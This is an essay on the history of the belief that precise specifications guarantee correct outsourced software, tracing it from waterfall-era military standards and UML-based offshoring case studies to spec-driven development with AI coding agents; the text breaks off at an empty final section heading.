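# Outsourcing and the belief that precise specifications guarantee correct software, from UML to AI prompting

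## What a specification is and why outsourcing came to depend on it

A software specification describes what a program must do. It is written to guide the people who build the program or to judge what they deliver. It may be an English sentence, a set of diagrams, a page of logic or a thousand-page requirements file. Specifications matter most when one organisation wants a program and another writes it, which is called outsourcing, or offshoring when the work moves to another country. Large buyers, including the US armed forces, have bought software this way for decades. The buyer's staff write the specification, outside firms bid, and the winner builds what the document describes.

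As outsourcing grew, so did the belief that anyone given a precise enough specification will return the right program. In the 2000s some companies acted on this belief by sending offshore programmers models in UML (the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams for describing software). Companies now act on it again in spec-driven development, where they give a written specification to an AI coding agent, a system that plans, writes, runs and tests code with little step-by-step direction. Judging the belief requires knowing what a specification can determine and what it leaves open, which computer science describes fairly exactly.

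### A set of permitted programs

MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a text for a course in software construction, defines a specification as a predicate on programs, meaning a test that any given program either passes or fails. The University of Washington's *Comparing procedure specs* expresses the same idea: "A specification denotes a set of procedures". The builder may deliver any program that passes, so the client knows that the program will meet the specification but not which program it will be.

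Suppose someone specifies a sorting function with a single requirement, that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two items out of order. So the writer adds that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This excludes the empty-list function and any function that drops duplicates. But a permitted function could still take a second or a month to sort a million names. When sorting employees by surname, it could keep two Smiths in their original order or swap them. Swapping them is harmless unless a clerk had already sorted the list by first name and was relying on that order.

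MIT calls a specification "underdetermined" when it allows several outputs for the same input. Its example is a search function that must return a position at which a given value occurs in a list. If the value occurs twice, one programmer may return the first position and another the last, and both meet the specification. Each program behaves predictably, but the specification leaves a choice open, which the programmer makes while writing the code. Clients should often want this, since it lets the programmer find a faster method without asking permission. It becomes harmful underspecification when the choice matters to the client.

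On this account, one specification is stronger than another if the programs that satisfy it are a strict subset of those that satisfy the other. A writer can shrink the set of programs that satisfy a specification in two ways. One is to promise more about the output, for example by requiring the first position of a value in a list where any position was acceptable before. The other is to demand less of the input, for example by allowing lists that contain the value at least once rather than exactly once.

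A specification can be precise in the everyday sense and still allow many wrong results. "The output is in order" is entirely precise, in that nobody could dispute whether a given list satisfies it, but it is nearly worthless as a specification of sorting because it allows any ordered list, whatever the input.

### Verification, validation and two forms of the belief

Verification checks that a program satisfies its specification, while validation checks that it serves the real need. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized validation as "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Pezze and Young, in their account of software testing, add that validation applies to the specification as well as the finished code, since analysts may have recorded something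 other than what the users need.

A program can pass one check and fail the other. If a payroll office needs its staff listed by hiring date but the specification calls for alphabetical order, a flawless alphabetical sort is in S but outside W. Testing the program against the specification won't reveal the mistake, because the specification itself is wrong.

The strong form of the belief is that handing over a sufficiently precise specification is enough to get the correct program. For this to be true, someone must be able to write, before the program exists, a specification whose S lies wholly inside W. Otherwise, the builder may follow the specification faithfully and still produce the wrong program. The builder must also deliver a program in S, or the code will be faulty even though the specification is good.

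The weak form holds only that a better specification makes a correct program more likely, but doesn't guarantee one. This is much easier to accept, though "better" still has to mean more than "longer" or "stricter". Each clause added to the payroll specification about accents and hyphens in surnames makes S smaller without bringing it closer to W.

### How writing the specification became a separate job

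Some division between specifying and programming is unavoidable as soon as two people share the work. MIT's *Specifications* (2016), a course text, tells students that they cannot delegate even a single function without a specification. On large projects, the division early became a sequence of stages. blogtactical7's *Before Waterfall* (2015) lists the stages in Benington's 1956 paper on producing large programs, where three layers of specification (operational, program and coding) come before any code. SICPERS's *The Cataract of Software Delivery* (2024) traces the same phased approach from Benington through a 1961 paper by Hosier to the document that later became famous for it.

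Winston Royce had spent nearly a decade on software for spacecraft missions when he published *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, a nine-page paper, in 1970. The paper begins with the simplest possible scheme, in which people analyse the problem and then write the code. Royce thought this adequate for a small program whose builders would also operate it. For a large program built for a customer, he set out a longer sequence: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing, operations. He observed that customers would rather not pay for the extra stages and developers would rather not carry them out, so management had to sell the idea to both.

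He wrote "I believe in this concept", but in the same sentence he said that the plain version of the sequence was "risky and invites failure". It was risky because testing came last, and until then developers had only analysed how the program would use time and storage, without seeing it run. If the test results broke some outside limit, the redesign could upset the requirements on which everything else rested, and the project might overrun its schedule or budget by as much as 100 per cent.

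Royce therefore proposed five additions: a preliminary design before analysis; very full documentation; a pilot version, so that the customer receives the second attempt; planned testing by specialists; and formal involvement of the customer along the way. He was severe about documentation, and would expect a 30-page specification to control the purchase of a $5 million piece of hardware but one of over 1,000 pages for $5 million of software. If a project's documents were badly deficient, he advised replacing the managers and stopping all other work until the documents were in order.

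Royce asked for longer specifications than almost anyone, but he did not expect the documents to be enough. He wrote that what a software design will do is "subject to wide interpretation even after previous agreement", and that a customer who gives the contractor free rein between the requirements and the finished system is inviting trouble. He held only the weak form of the belief.

Later writers named the sequence the waterfall model and have disagreed since about whether Royce supported it. *Systems and Software Engineering in Defense Information Technology Acquisition Programs*, from the National Academies, presents him as a critic who described a flawed method in order to replace it. Leanpub's *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* argues the opposite, citing a line that writers who hold the first view tend to omit, where Royce called the approach "fundamentally sound". Royce's paper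 supports the second reading, since all five of his additions keep the basic order. But the Leanpub chapter goes slightly too far in saying that none of his loops return to the requirements. Under his first addition, a bad preliminary design can send the team back to them before final design begins.

### Military contracting standards

Royce probably did not give the Pentagon its method. Leanpub's chapter shows from citation records that hardly anyone outside the defence contractor TRW cited his paper before a conference reprinted it in 1987, and that two TRW engineers had recommended it in 1976 as a clear explanation of what military standards already required. Those standards grew out of buying equipment. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-490A Specification Practices*, which prescribed a uniform format for specifications, lists software as type B5, directly after "Facility or Ship".

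In June 1985 the Department of Defense issued *Defense System Software Development* (DOD-STD-2167), a 95-page standard for the software in defence systems. Under clause 4.1, the contractor "shall implement" a cycle of six phases: software requirements, preliminary design, detailed design, coding and unit testing, component testing, and testing of the complete software item. Larman and Basili, in *Iterative and Incremental Development* (2003), describe this as a strict single pass through the stages. They also report that the standard's principal creator came to regret it. By their account, he had asked around at the time and heard that the sequential model was excellent, but had not heard of building software in repeated small versions.

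The wording of the standard is milder than that history suggests. *Defense System Software Development* (Department of Defense, 1985) allows for "incremental build" and notes that phases typically overlap. But a task force under Frederick Brooks, the computer scientist who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system, told the Pentagon that the rules, as officials interpreted them, made modern methods hard to use (Defense Science Board, 1987). Its report described the usual sequence as formal specification, request for bids, contract, delivery, installation and maintenance, and blamed this "document-driven, specify-then-build approach" for much of the mismatch between what users needed and what they got.

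Brooks's group proposed a remedy less radical than its diagnosis. It wanted two competing contractors to work out the specification with users and try it in a prototype, which it estimated would usually cost under a tenth of the total. Requirements would stay open until perhaps a third of the way through the procurement. After that, the group thought a single competitively bid contract for construction was quite appropriate. It kept the handover but changed how the specification should be developed and when it should be frozen.

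The department revised its standard in 1988 and replaced it in December 1994 with MIL-STD-498. Larman and Basili note that under the new standard, the requirements might not be complete until the last of several builds. Practice changed more slowly. When Congress ordered another study three decades after Brooks's, the Defense Innovation Board considered reprinting the old one. Its *DIB SWAP Supporting Documents* (2019) says that the 1987 study "pretty much said it all" and that "little seems to be changing".

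### Offshoring and the fixed price

Commercial buyers, meanwhile, came to depend on specifications as more of their software was written abroad. Indian software firms at first sent programmers to work in their clients' offices overseas. During the 1990s, better data links let them do more of the work in India, and the rush to fix computer dates before 2000 brought them many new Western clients. By the mid-2000s, a bank in Europe or the United States could give an entire project to a team in Bangalore paid far less than the bank's own programmers.

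Distance and time differences worsened the existing problems of contracting for software. *Contracting For Computer Software Development* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, examined how federal agencies bought custom programs from outside suppliers. It explains that contracting adds a link between users and developers, requires the buyer to define the problem so that outsiders can understand it, and makes progress harder to observe. In one case, officials told the auditors that they could not review the work because the contractor was doing it on its own premises. A programmer who starts work as the client goes to bed can't ask what a requirement means as easily as one down the corridor, so has to rely mainly on the document and may well guess.

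Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers specified software for a set sum, whatever the work costs. Each added feature reduces the supplier's margin and each omitted one increases it, so once the two sides have signed, each has a motive to read any gap in the specification in its own favour. They therefore need a text that defines what the client is paying for and when the work is finished.

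GAO's auditors concluded that an agency may be able to buy programming at a firm fixed price once it has completed its detailed design. If it hasn't yet defined its requirements, nobody knows how much work there will be, so it might need a phased contract that reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee.

Several of the nine projects studied closely had ignored this. One county signed a firm-fixed-price contract before it had any functional specification. It could not make the contractor finish for that price, and its own programmers spent about $17,000 getting the system to work. Another agency settled its requirements in conversation and put nothing in writing, so it could not require the contractor to perform. A third let the contractor write the criteria for judging the contractor's own work.

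The contracts for the nine projects totaled $6.8 million, and $119,000 worth of the software was usable as delivered. The auditors warned that this figure does not represent contracts in general, because some of the cases had come to them as known failures. Their survey of 113 federal project officers is a better guide, and half of those officers said that cost overruns happened more often than not. GAO listed inadequately specified requirements among the causes in seven of the nine cases, which is decent support for the weak form of the belief. It does not support the strong form, because poor inspection and testing were also among the causes in five.

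A specification defined what counted as finished software, which helped everyone involved. The buyer could send the same document to several bidders and compare their prices for the same work. The supplier could estimate the work and charge extra for anything the document left out. Lawyers could use it as evidence in a dispute, and programmers had a fixed target. Some advisers also wanted to quantify the work. In *Function Points Litigation*, Jones recommended basing contracts on function points, a measure of software size, partly to deal with requirements that grow after the contract is signed.

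None of these uses requires the strong form to be true. The contract works as long as both sides agree on what S covers, and a supplier can satisfy every clause and be paid for a program that nobody can use. But a buyer's manager who commits the whole budget at signing, based on a document, is already acting as though that document describes the right program.

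## The package router and the arguments that a specification cannot be finished first

A buyer who relies on a specification when signing a contract also assumes that it could be finished before anyone started building. In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, rejected this assumption in a short paper, *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*. They gave two reasons why a specification has to change during implementation.

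A specification may change during implementation because the available technology cannot deliver what it asks for. A stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest item first, can in theory grow without limit, but programmers who store it in an array may have to give it a maximum depth. Implementation can also suggest something worth adding. Programmers writing a text editor's search command may reuse an existing pattern-matching routine, notice that it accepts wild cards, and add wild cards to the specification.

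Neither man opposed specifications. Their research group had designed a formal specification language, Gist, and wanted computers to help turn Gist specifications into programs. Their main example was the controller of a package router, a machine that sorts parcels into bins.

### A machine for sorting packages

The package router example came from Germany. Hommel's *Vergleich verschiedener Spezifikationsverfahren am Beispiel einer Paketverteilanlage* (1980) collected treatments of the same sorting plant by engineers at Siemens and other firms, each using a different method of specification or design. The Gist researchers worked from an English version of the plant's description.

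Packages enter a source station one at a time, at random intervals. They slide down through pipes that branch like a tree, with a two-way switch at each fork and a bin at the end of each branch. The controller can read a package's destination only at the source station. Each switch has a sensor at its entrance and one on each exit pipe, and the controller can change a switch's setting only while the switch is empty.

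The owner of such a plant wants every package to reach the bin it is addressed to. That requirement is short and entirely precise, yet the description asks only that the controller route packages correctly "whenever possible". The requirement is weaker because of how the machine works, and the reasons show how each decision about building the machine changes what can be specified.

Packages slide through the router by gravity, and because friction varies, one may catch up with another. If a package bound for the right branch enters the switch before the one ahead, bound for the left, is out of it, the controller can't change the setting, and the second package follows the first to the left. No program can prevent this, so no program could satisfy a specification that required every package to reach its correct destination. The writer therefore has to permit some failures.

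The next problem is deciding which failures to permit, since "whenever possible" could excuse almost anything. The Gist version says that a package must never be in a switch set the wrong way for it if, at some earlier moment, the switch was empty and that package was the next one due. In the example, the second package was never next in line at an empty switch, so the error is allowed under the specification. If it had followed a few feet behind, the controller could have set the switch correctly, and the same error would be a fault. Nobody could have written this rule before choosing the switches, because it depends on when they can move.

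The designers also tried to make bunching rarer. The source station holds a package back for a fixed time if its destination differs from that of the package before it. Otherwise the station releases it at once, because packages going to the same bin can bunch without harm. According to the description, the delay may not be long enough to prevent every error. With a longer delay, the router would make fewer errors but sort fewer packages an hour, and the owner's original sentence gives no basis for deciding how long the delay should be.

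A misrouted package can't reach its own bin because it can't go back through the pipes. The description therefore allows it to end up in any other bin, but requires the router to signal its arrival. The Gist version also leaves misrouted packages out of the list of those due at each switch, so that the controller can set the switch for a package that may still reach it. The original sentence included none of this because it did not allow for misrouted packages.

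A last difficulty is that a Gist specification may refer to the position of any package at any moment, whereas the real controller receives only a destination at the top and signals from sensors further down that don't identify the package. It has to store the order in which packages left the source and use it to determine which one has just passed. This works only because packages can't overtake one another in a pipe. Writers of Gist specifications often forgot to state such facts at first, perhaps because they seemed too trivial.

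### Limits, foresight and how far the example reaches

The router illustrates both of Swartout and Balzer's causes. Gravity and the locking switches limited what anyone could build, so the specification could no longer require correct routing for every package, only for those that had a chance of reaching their destination. The signal for misrouted packages and the exemption for matching destinations came from imperfect foresight. Both are sensible, but only someone who already had this machine in mind would think to specify them.

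The two causes call for different precautions. An engineer who knows the switches can report their limits before anyone signs a contract. A lack of foresight is harder to guard against, because the specification's writer would have to imagine the consequences of a design that nobody has chosen yet. A clever enough writer might manage it, but only by designing the machine in their head, which means implementation has begun before the specification is finished.

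Hommel's collection, though, shows the limits of the argument. Once the pipes, switches and sensors were settled, the description was stable enough for engineers at several firms to work on the same controller. The router example therefore shows that a specification cannot be finished before anyone has thought about how to build the system, but it may still be possible to hand one over later. Brooks's task force proposed roughly this when it told the Pentagon to prototype first and then contract for construction. The example is also small, was chosen to support an argument, and involves moving parts. Software that only handles records meets fewer physical limits, and a maximum stack depth may never matter in practice. Evidence from real projects is needed to show how often implementation forces a change that the client would care about.

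Feather (1984), a colleague of Swartout and Balzer, described the problem from the tool-builder's side in *Specification and Transformation*. He called a specification a contract between specifier and implementor, and expected the contract to change over time. He gave five reasons why turning Gist into working programs would remain a joint effort between a skilled person and a computer for all but trivial specifications. Four concern weaknesses in the tools, such as techniques that did not cover every case or that combined badly. Better tools can remove these weaknesses, and coding agents have already removed much of the difficulty. The fifth reason is that discoveries during implementation may suggest changes to the specification. Even with a perfect tool, implementation would lead to such discoveries, and someone would have to decide what to do about them.

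Yet specifying first does often succeed, as Berry and Wing (1984) pointed out from their own work in specification and verification. So does building a prototype first. They suggested that both methods work because the implementation is the second time that people think carefully through the problem. If they are right, outsourcing may lose part of the benefit, because the client's analysts and the contractor's programmers each think the problem through only once.

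### What documents fail to pass on

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) gave reasons to doubt that improved documents would be enough for a contractor, even if the buyer had first built a version and written down everything learned from it. Naur held that the main thing programmers produce is their own understanding of how the program works, why it has the form it has and how it relates to the world. He called this understanding a theory, in the sense of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can explain and justify what they do as well as do it.

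His chief evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written it, and group B was extending it to handle a larger language. Group B was highly motivated and had the full program text and written discussion of the design. Naur reports that in several major cases group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure.

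The documents described at length the facilities that group B failed to use. In Naur's second case, programmers who had both the documentation and guidance from the producer's staff kept running into difficulties with a large system. The producer's own programmers, who worked with the system continuously, traced the difficulties to poor understanding of the existing documents and resolved them easily. Swartout and Balzer describe specifications that lack something their writers have yet to learn. In Naur's cases, the writers knew the information and wrote it down, but the readers still missed it, so a longer document would not obviously have helped.

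Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. Its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory. Naur thought the problems people have in modifying programs come from treating programming as the production of text.

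Two anecdotes are thin support for a claim this broad, and they bear on the strong form of the belief less directly than they may seem. Group B was changing an existing program, and Naur complains that its patches spoiled the structure, but a program with a spoiled structure can still give correct output. A contractor who builds a new program from a specification forms their own theory while building it, and the program may do exactly what the client asked. If Naur is right, the delivered code and documents are not everything the client needs for the next ten years. Outsourcing is still possible where the same team stays with the program, or where newcomers can work beside the people who built it.

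Barn and Clark, replying to Naur in 2011, objected that people must be able to state a theory independently of the program. They argued that if a theory can be shown to meet the requirements only through the program, the test comes too late in the system's life. This is a good reason to want a written statement that people can examine early, but it does not show that the statement can contain everything the builders will know. Group B's experience suggests that even a full statement may leave its readers without knowledge they need.

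### Whether programming is construction

The hope that a contractor can build software from a document comes largely from the building trade, where an architect draws a house and a contractor builds it. In *What Is Software Design?*, Reeves (1992) thought that people had misapplied the comparison, because in software the compiler does the construction. It turns source code into a running program in minutes and at almost no cost. The source code therefore corresponds to the architect's drawings, and the programmer who writes it is still designing. The introduction to *Code as Design* (2005), a collection of his essays, calls the source code "the only final and true representation" of the design.

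If Reeves is right, there is no manual construction stage to outsource. A buyer who sends a specification abroad and expects routine labour in return is commissioning design work, and should choose, pay and supervise the contractor accordingly. Reeves also wrote that software desperately needs good design at every level and that designers should use any chart or notation that helps. He complained that people kept misreading him as telling programmers to skip planning.

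In his thirteen-year retrospective, *What Is Software Design*, Reeves (2005) recalls that he had expected a rebuttal from some industry expert. Walden Mathews offers a modest one on the C2 Wiki page *The Source Code Is The Design*. He was not persuaded that source code is, in practice, the design and not the product. He describes software development as a chain of loosely connected artifacts and sees no reason to call any one of them the design.

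Whether programming is called design matters less to a buyer than who makes which decisions. A programmer who chooses how to store a list of employees is designing, but the client may be happy with any choice that keeps the list correct. Reeves refutes the analogy with bricklaying, but not the strong form of the belief. Someone could accept that contractors do design work and still hold that a good enough specification permits only acceptable designs. Reeves does warn that many decisions remain when the specification is finished, and any of them may turn out to matter.

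Reeves also argued, according to danielread's *The Code Is The Design*, a post announcing the collection, that building a design and then testing it is cheaper and easier than checking it any other way. *Code Complete*, a widely read programming handbook, argues nearly the opposite, that correcting a design is cheaper than finding the mistake after coding and fixing the finished code. Each view is plausible for a different kind of mistake. Reviewing a design on paper may reveal a contradiction between two rules in an afternoon, but a confusing screen may go unnoticed until somebody tries to use it. Coding agents strengthen Reeves's case because they make a trial version much cheaper to build.

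### Precision in English and the promise of automatic programming

Writing such a detailed specification in ordinary language may not make the work easier. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made this argument in a note from the late 1970s on what he called the foolishness of natural-language programming. Its supporters assumed that the total work of producing a program was fixed, so a machine that understood English would take over some of the person's share. Dijkstra replied that the amount of work depends on how the person and the machine communicate, and a bad choice can give both of them more to do. The simple rules of formal notation automatically exclude a great deal of nonsense that people writing in English have to exclude by constant care. He pointed to mathematics, which by his account stalled while people did it in words and pictures and advanced once they had symbols.

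Recent writers have applied the point to AI. Rickard, in *The Spec Layer*, follows Dijkstra in arguing that people must still do the work of being precise when they move from code to prose. Gonzalez, on the blog Haskell for all, argues that a specification detailed enough to reliably generate a program turns into something like code.

Dijkstra's argument rules out the idea that using English removes the work of being precise. It has less force where the client doesn't need precision. Someone who asks a coding agent for a list of employees sorted by surname can rely on the agent to follow ordinary conventions about capital letters and blank entries, without spelling them out. This saves work on every choice the client would be content to delegate. Somebody still has to notice and make the other choices, such as whether two employees named Smith keep their earlier order.

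Experience with Gist also complicates the case for formal notation. Its designers gave exact meanings to expressions modeled on English, such as "the last message I received", but Feather admits that Gist specifications were still hard to read. Swartout wrote a program that paraphrased them in English, and even experienced Gist users found it helpful for locating errors, apparently because they noticed things in the English that they had overlooked in the notation. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people still have to understand the specification to judge whether it describes what they need. Plain English helped them do that, an advantage that Dijkstra's argument does not allow for.

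In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on dividing programs into modules, argued that nobody could produce trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Some of its supporters were counting on automatic programming, hoping that a machine could do the programming. Parnas wrote that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. In the 1950s people used it for the first compilers, which spared programmers a great deal of detail but still required them to state what they wanted in a language the compiler accepted.

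If the remark is right, people will never get exact programs without giving exact instructions. Tools can still save a great deal of work, and generators for sorting programs already produced good code from a few parameters. But the remark is partly a matter of definition, because anyone who counts every sufficiently exact instruction as programming can never be proved wrong. It also fits coding agents imperfectly. A compiler has to respect the meaning that a programming language assigns to each statement, but an English request to an agent has no such fixed meaning, and two runs may settle its open questions differently. The agent does more of the work than Parnas's compilers did, but gives less assurance about the result.

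### Writing the ideal documents anyway

Parnas still thought specifications were worth writing. In 1986 he and Paul Clements published *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, which begins by conceding most of the case against finishing the specification first. Clients rarely know exactly what they want. Designers discover many of the relevant details only while building, and some of these force them to revise earlier decisions. Even if people had all the facts, they couldn't keep them all in mind at once. Outside events also change the requirements.

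Parnas and Clements nonetheless advised teams to follow the ideal order as far as they could, and to produce the documents that an ideal project would have produced. They said a team that learns something late should correct the requirements document as though it had known from the start, and record which alternatives it rejected and why. They compared this to mathematics, where a published proof is far tidier than the work that led to it. *Code Complete*, which refers readers to their paper, likewise describes design as a sloppy process that involves many false steps but produces a tidy result.

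The advice serves people who join the project later. A reviewer can check the program against a clean statement of what it should do, and a new programmer can learn from that statement without going through every earlier mistake. Naur's compiler case casts doubt on the second use, since group B had plenty of written explanation. Parnas and Clements could answer that most documentation is badly organised and that theirs would be better. Naur doesn't say how well group A had arranged its documents, so his case can't show whether they would be right.

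The tidy specification that Parnas and Clements recommend reaches its final form alongside the program, which is too late for a buyer to invite bids on it. It also misleads readers about how it was written, so a manager who admires the finished document from the last project may expect to have one like it at the start of the next.

Some advocates of spec-driven development now accept that the specification will keep changing. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, denies that the practice revives the old sequence of stages, and describes specifications as living documents under version control, from which the implementation flows. Brooker also writes for the blog of Kiro, a spec-driven development tool, and so has an interest in defending the practice. This position answers Swartout and Balzer by giving up the claim that the specification comes first and stays fixed.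 Under a fixed-price contract, though, each revision can mean a negotiation over who pays. With a coding agent, a revision may require only another run, if someone on the client's side notices what needs to change.

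## Two projects that sent UML models to offshore programmers

Well before coding agents, software companies wanted to rebuild a program cheaply every time its specification changed. In the early 2000s, some of them drew the specification in UML, used a tool to generate as much of the code as possible, and sent the remaining programming abroad. They hoped that diagrams precise enough for a machine to read would leave programmers there little to misunderstand. Published figures exist for two such projects. The method's promoters reported one as a great success, and researchers followed the other for two years.

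### From a model to a program

The best-known version of the method is Model Driven Architecture (MDA), from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium that maintains the UML standard. According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, its members voted in late 2001 to base the consortium's standards on MDA. That November, *Developing in OMG's Model-Driven Architecture* (Siegel, 2001) described how a project would run.

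Work begins with a platform-independent model, which describes what the business needs without specifying a server, database or programming language. Suppose a wholesaler wants a program for taking orders. A class diagram has a box for customers, with their names and addresses, and a box for orders, with dates and totals. A line between the boxes shows that one customer may place many orders, and a written constraint forbids negative totals. An activity diagram, which resembles a flowchart, shows the steps from taking an order to sending the invoice. Siegel wanted business experts to build this model with modelling experts, so that they could confirm it was complete and correct before anyone wrote code.

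Designers then add technical requirements that hold on any platform, such as which data the program must store permanently. Once they have chosen a platform, a tool translates the model into a platform-specific one. The wholesaler's customer box might become a database table and a Java class that reads and writes it. The tool flags ambiguities in the model for a programmer to resolve. Siegel listed four degrees of automation for this step, from fully manual to fully automatic. He expected tools to quickly reach the third, in which the tool produces a skeleton for people to complete.

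A tool generates source code and configuration files from the platform-specific model. Programmers write whatever the tool cannot generate, and an ordinary compiler turns everything into a running program. The tool could probably produce the wholesaler's order forms and database code, but a programmer might have to write the rule for calculating discounts. Siegel conceded that generating new algorithms, such as those for pricing financial derivatives, might remain impractical.

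OMG's official *MDA Guide Version 1.0.1* (Miller and Mukerji, eds., 2003) asks readers to imagine a construction worker who cranks a blueprint through a machine and sees the foundation appear. It calls generating software from models "truly just another level of compilation". InformIT's *Exploring the Role of Executable UML in Model-Driven Architecture*, a book extract, gives the historical argument for this view. Programmers had moved from soldered wires to machine code, then to assembly language and Fortran, and at each step sceptics said automatic translation could not handle problems as intricate as theirs.

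If the comparison with compilers is right, a model is a program in a higher-level language, much as Parnas said of automatic programming. In that case, the people who draw the model are already programming, and the offshore team receives only what the translator couldn't handle.

### M1 Global's twelve months

M1 Global Solutions, founded in November 2003, wanted to sell software that handled a company's dealings with its customers by web, voice and email. It had little money and about a year to get a test version to market. Its own experts described the application in a UML model, and an offshore team averaging 20 people turned the model into code using a generator called MDE. The firm's managers had used offshore programmers before and found that the cost of communicating with them cancelled much of the saving.

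OMG's *Model Driven Software Development and Offshore Outsourcing* (2004) presents the project as proof that the method works. David Zygmont, M1's chief technology officer, says in it that his staff would model what they wanted and the offshore team "would then build exactly what was modeled". The finished application had 161 screens and 177,963 lines of code. MDE generated 112,506 of the lines, or 63 per cent, and people wrote the other 65,457. The work took 12 months and cost $1,007,354. OMG compared the project with two alternatives, and the last column below gives corrected versions of OMG's percentages.

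| | Hand-written lines | Total cost | OMG's "percent savings" | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US programmers, no generator (estimate) | 177,963 | $6,198,812 | n/a | n/a |
| US programmers with MDE (estimate) | 65,457 | $2,280,000 | 272% | 63% |
| Offshore programmers with MDE | 65,457 | $1,007,354 | 615% | 84% |

A cost cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, but OMG reported larger savings because it divided the estimated US cost by each lower cost and labelled the ratio a saving.

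The corrected savings still depend on a US project that never took place. OMG multiplied $34.83 by the number of lines in the finished program, which assumes that US programmers would have typed all the generated lines too. Generated code can be long and repetitive, and programmers working by hand might have written far less. OMG's figure of 32 months for the US project seems to come from the same ratio, since 12 months multiplied by 177,963 and divided by 65,457 is about 32.6.

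OMG also reports a cost of $5.66 per hand-written line, but that is the total cost divided by all 177,963 lines. The cost per line that people wrote was $15.39, which is still less than half the US rate. Saving $7,500 a month in wages on each of 20 programmers for a year comes to $1.8 million, but OMG reports a net saving of just over $1.2 million and does not explain the difference.

After these corrections, M1 still got a large application in a year for about a million dollars, which is impressive. It is harder to tell whether it was the right application. OMG dated its account November 2004, only a year after M1's founding, so customers can hardly have used the product for long. The account includes no defect counts or customer opinions. Both parties also had something to promote, since OMG was campaigning for MDA and M1 was the main sponsor of the MDE tool.

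Zygmont's remark sounds like the strong form of the belief, but other details in OMG's account point to the weak form. The two teams created and revised the requirements throughout the project. They produced over half a million lines of code, more than three times as much as the final version contained. The tool may have regenerated much of that code easily. Even so, the model kept changing while the offshore team implemented it so exactly, as Swartout and Balzer would have predicted.

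M1 was well placed to handle the changes. It was building its own product, so the people who drew the model also decided what the product should do. OMG states the saving as a monthly sum per programmer, which suggests that M1 paid for time and had no fixed price to renegotiate at each revision.

### A mortgage system built in the Netherlands and India

*Architecture design in global and model-centric software development* (Heijstek, 2012) gives a fuller and less flattering account of a similar project, which Heijstek studied with his colleague Michel Chaudron. The Dutch subsidiary of an international IT company was building a system to support a large financial institution's mortgage business. The project lasted 24 months and involved 32 people, only four of whom had worked on a model-driven project before. Four designers drew the models in the Netherlands, where some of the developers also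 worked. Another six developers and six testers worked in India.

The team drew 386 diagrams, most of them activity diagrams showing how a user moves from screen to screen. A generator produced about 90 per cent of the code from the models, and developers wrote the rest, including the more complex screens and parts of the business logic.

Before release the team recorded 631 defects, or about 0.32 per function point. The average was 0.52 for 22 projects of similar size at the same organisation that were not model-driven. This is decent evidence that generating code reduces mistakes, though the team found its defects unusually late. It had found about 10 per cent of them by 40 per cent of the way through the project, compared with 35 per cent on conventional projects. Heijstek notes that nobody had yet adapted the usual quality checks to model-driven work, so the testers may also have missed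 some defects. The benefit was more limited in an earlier experiment that Panach, Dieste and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Model-Driven Development Claims with Respect to Quality*. Software developed from models passed significantly more of their checks only when the problem was relatively complex.

Heijstek and Chaudron interviewed the lead architect six times over two years, and also spoke to designers, developers, managers and others. Everyone agreed that the models made communication easier, which supports Zygmont on this point. Each model had a number, so a requirements engineer and a project manager could be sure they were discussing the same thing. Staff also travelled between the two countries less than is usual for such a project.

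They also revealed problems that do not appear in OMG's account. The generator had taken over the easy code, so developers were left with the difficult code, which had to work with several software frameworks at once. Some junior developers could not cope, and the project had to replace them. This weakens the financial case for going offshore, because the generator does the routine work that a client hopes to buy cheaply. Heijstek adds that it was hard to judge from a distance whether candidates for the offshore team had the necessary skills.

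No existing generator could produce what this client wanted, so a separate group of developers built and maintained one. The generator soon became a separate project with its own architecture, stakeholders and defect tracking. The designers also needed a lot of help, because ordinary UML gives them a great deal of freedom but this generator accepted only models that followed strict rules. The architect, in the Netherlands, held intensive video training sessions every day for the team in India.

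Siegel had counted on business experts to build and check the model. Here, one group of requirements engineers agreed to model only if they did not have to do "programming". A group of business analysts refused to use the UML tool because they considered it technical work, and eventually left the project. These analysts were among the people best able to notice that a model described the wrong thing.

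One model did describe the client's business incorrectly. The contractor had chosen the method mainly because it already owned a model of part of the Dutch mortgage business, drawn up with analysts who knew that business well. Many of the analysts' assumptions did not match how this client worked, and the team had to redevelop the model. Although the original was precise enough to generate code from, somebody still had to learn the client's business to find out whether the model fitted it.

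Navigation between screens caused more rework. The modelling rules required an arrow from each screen to every screen a user could open directly from it. Well into the project, the team learned that users had to be able to reach most screens from most others. Fifty such screens would need 2,450 arrows. On a conventional project, programmers would probably have dealt with this in the code. Here the team had to change the architecture and the rules for generating code, and then rework all the models.

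The project badly overran its schedule and budget. Heijstek attributes much of this to managers who estimated zero hours for some of the client's extra requests because the existing model already supported them. The new functions still needed testing and documentation, and some needed hand-written code. That was poor management, though it is an easy mistake to make when a tool makes new features seem to require no work. Inexperience probably explains some of the other problems, and a second project with the same people and generator might have gone better.

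The models also kept changing after the designers had drawn them. About 72 per cent of the model elements existed a third of the way through the development period, and the team spent the remaining two-thirds altering them. The average model went through more than 12 versions.

### What the offshore programmers received

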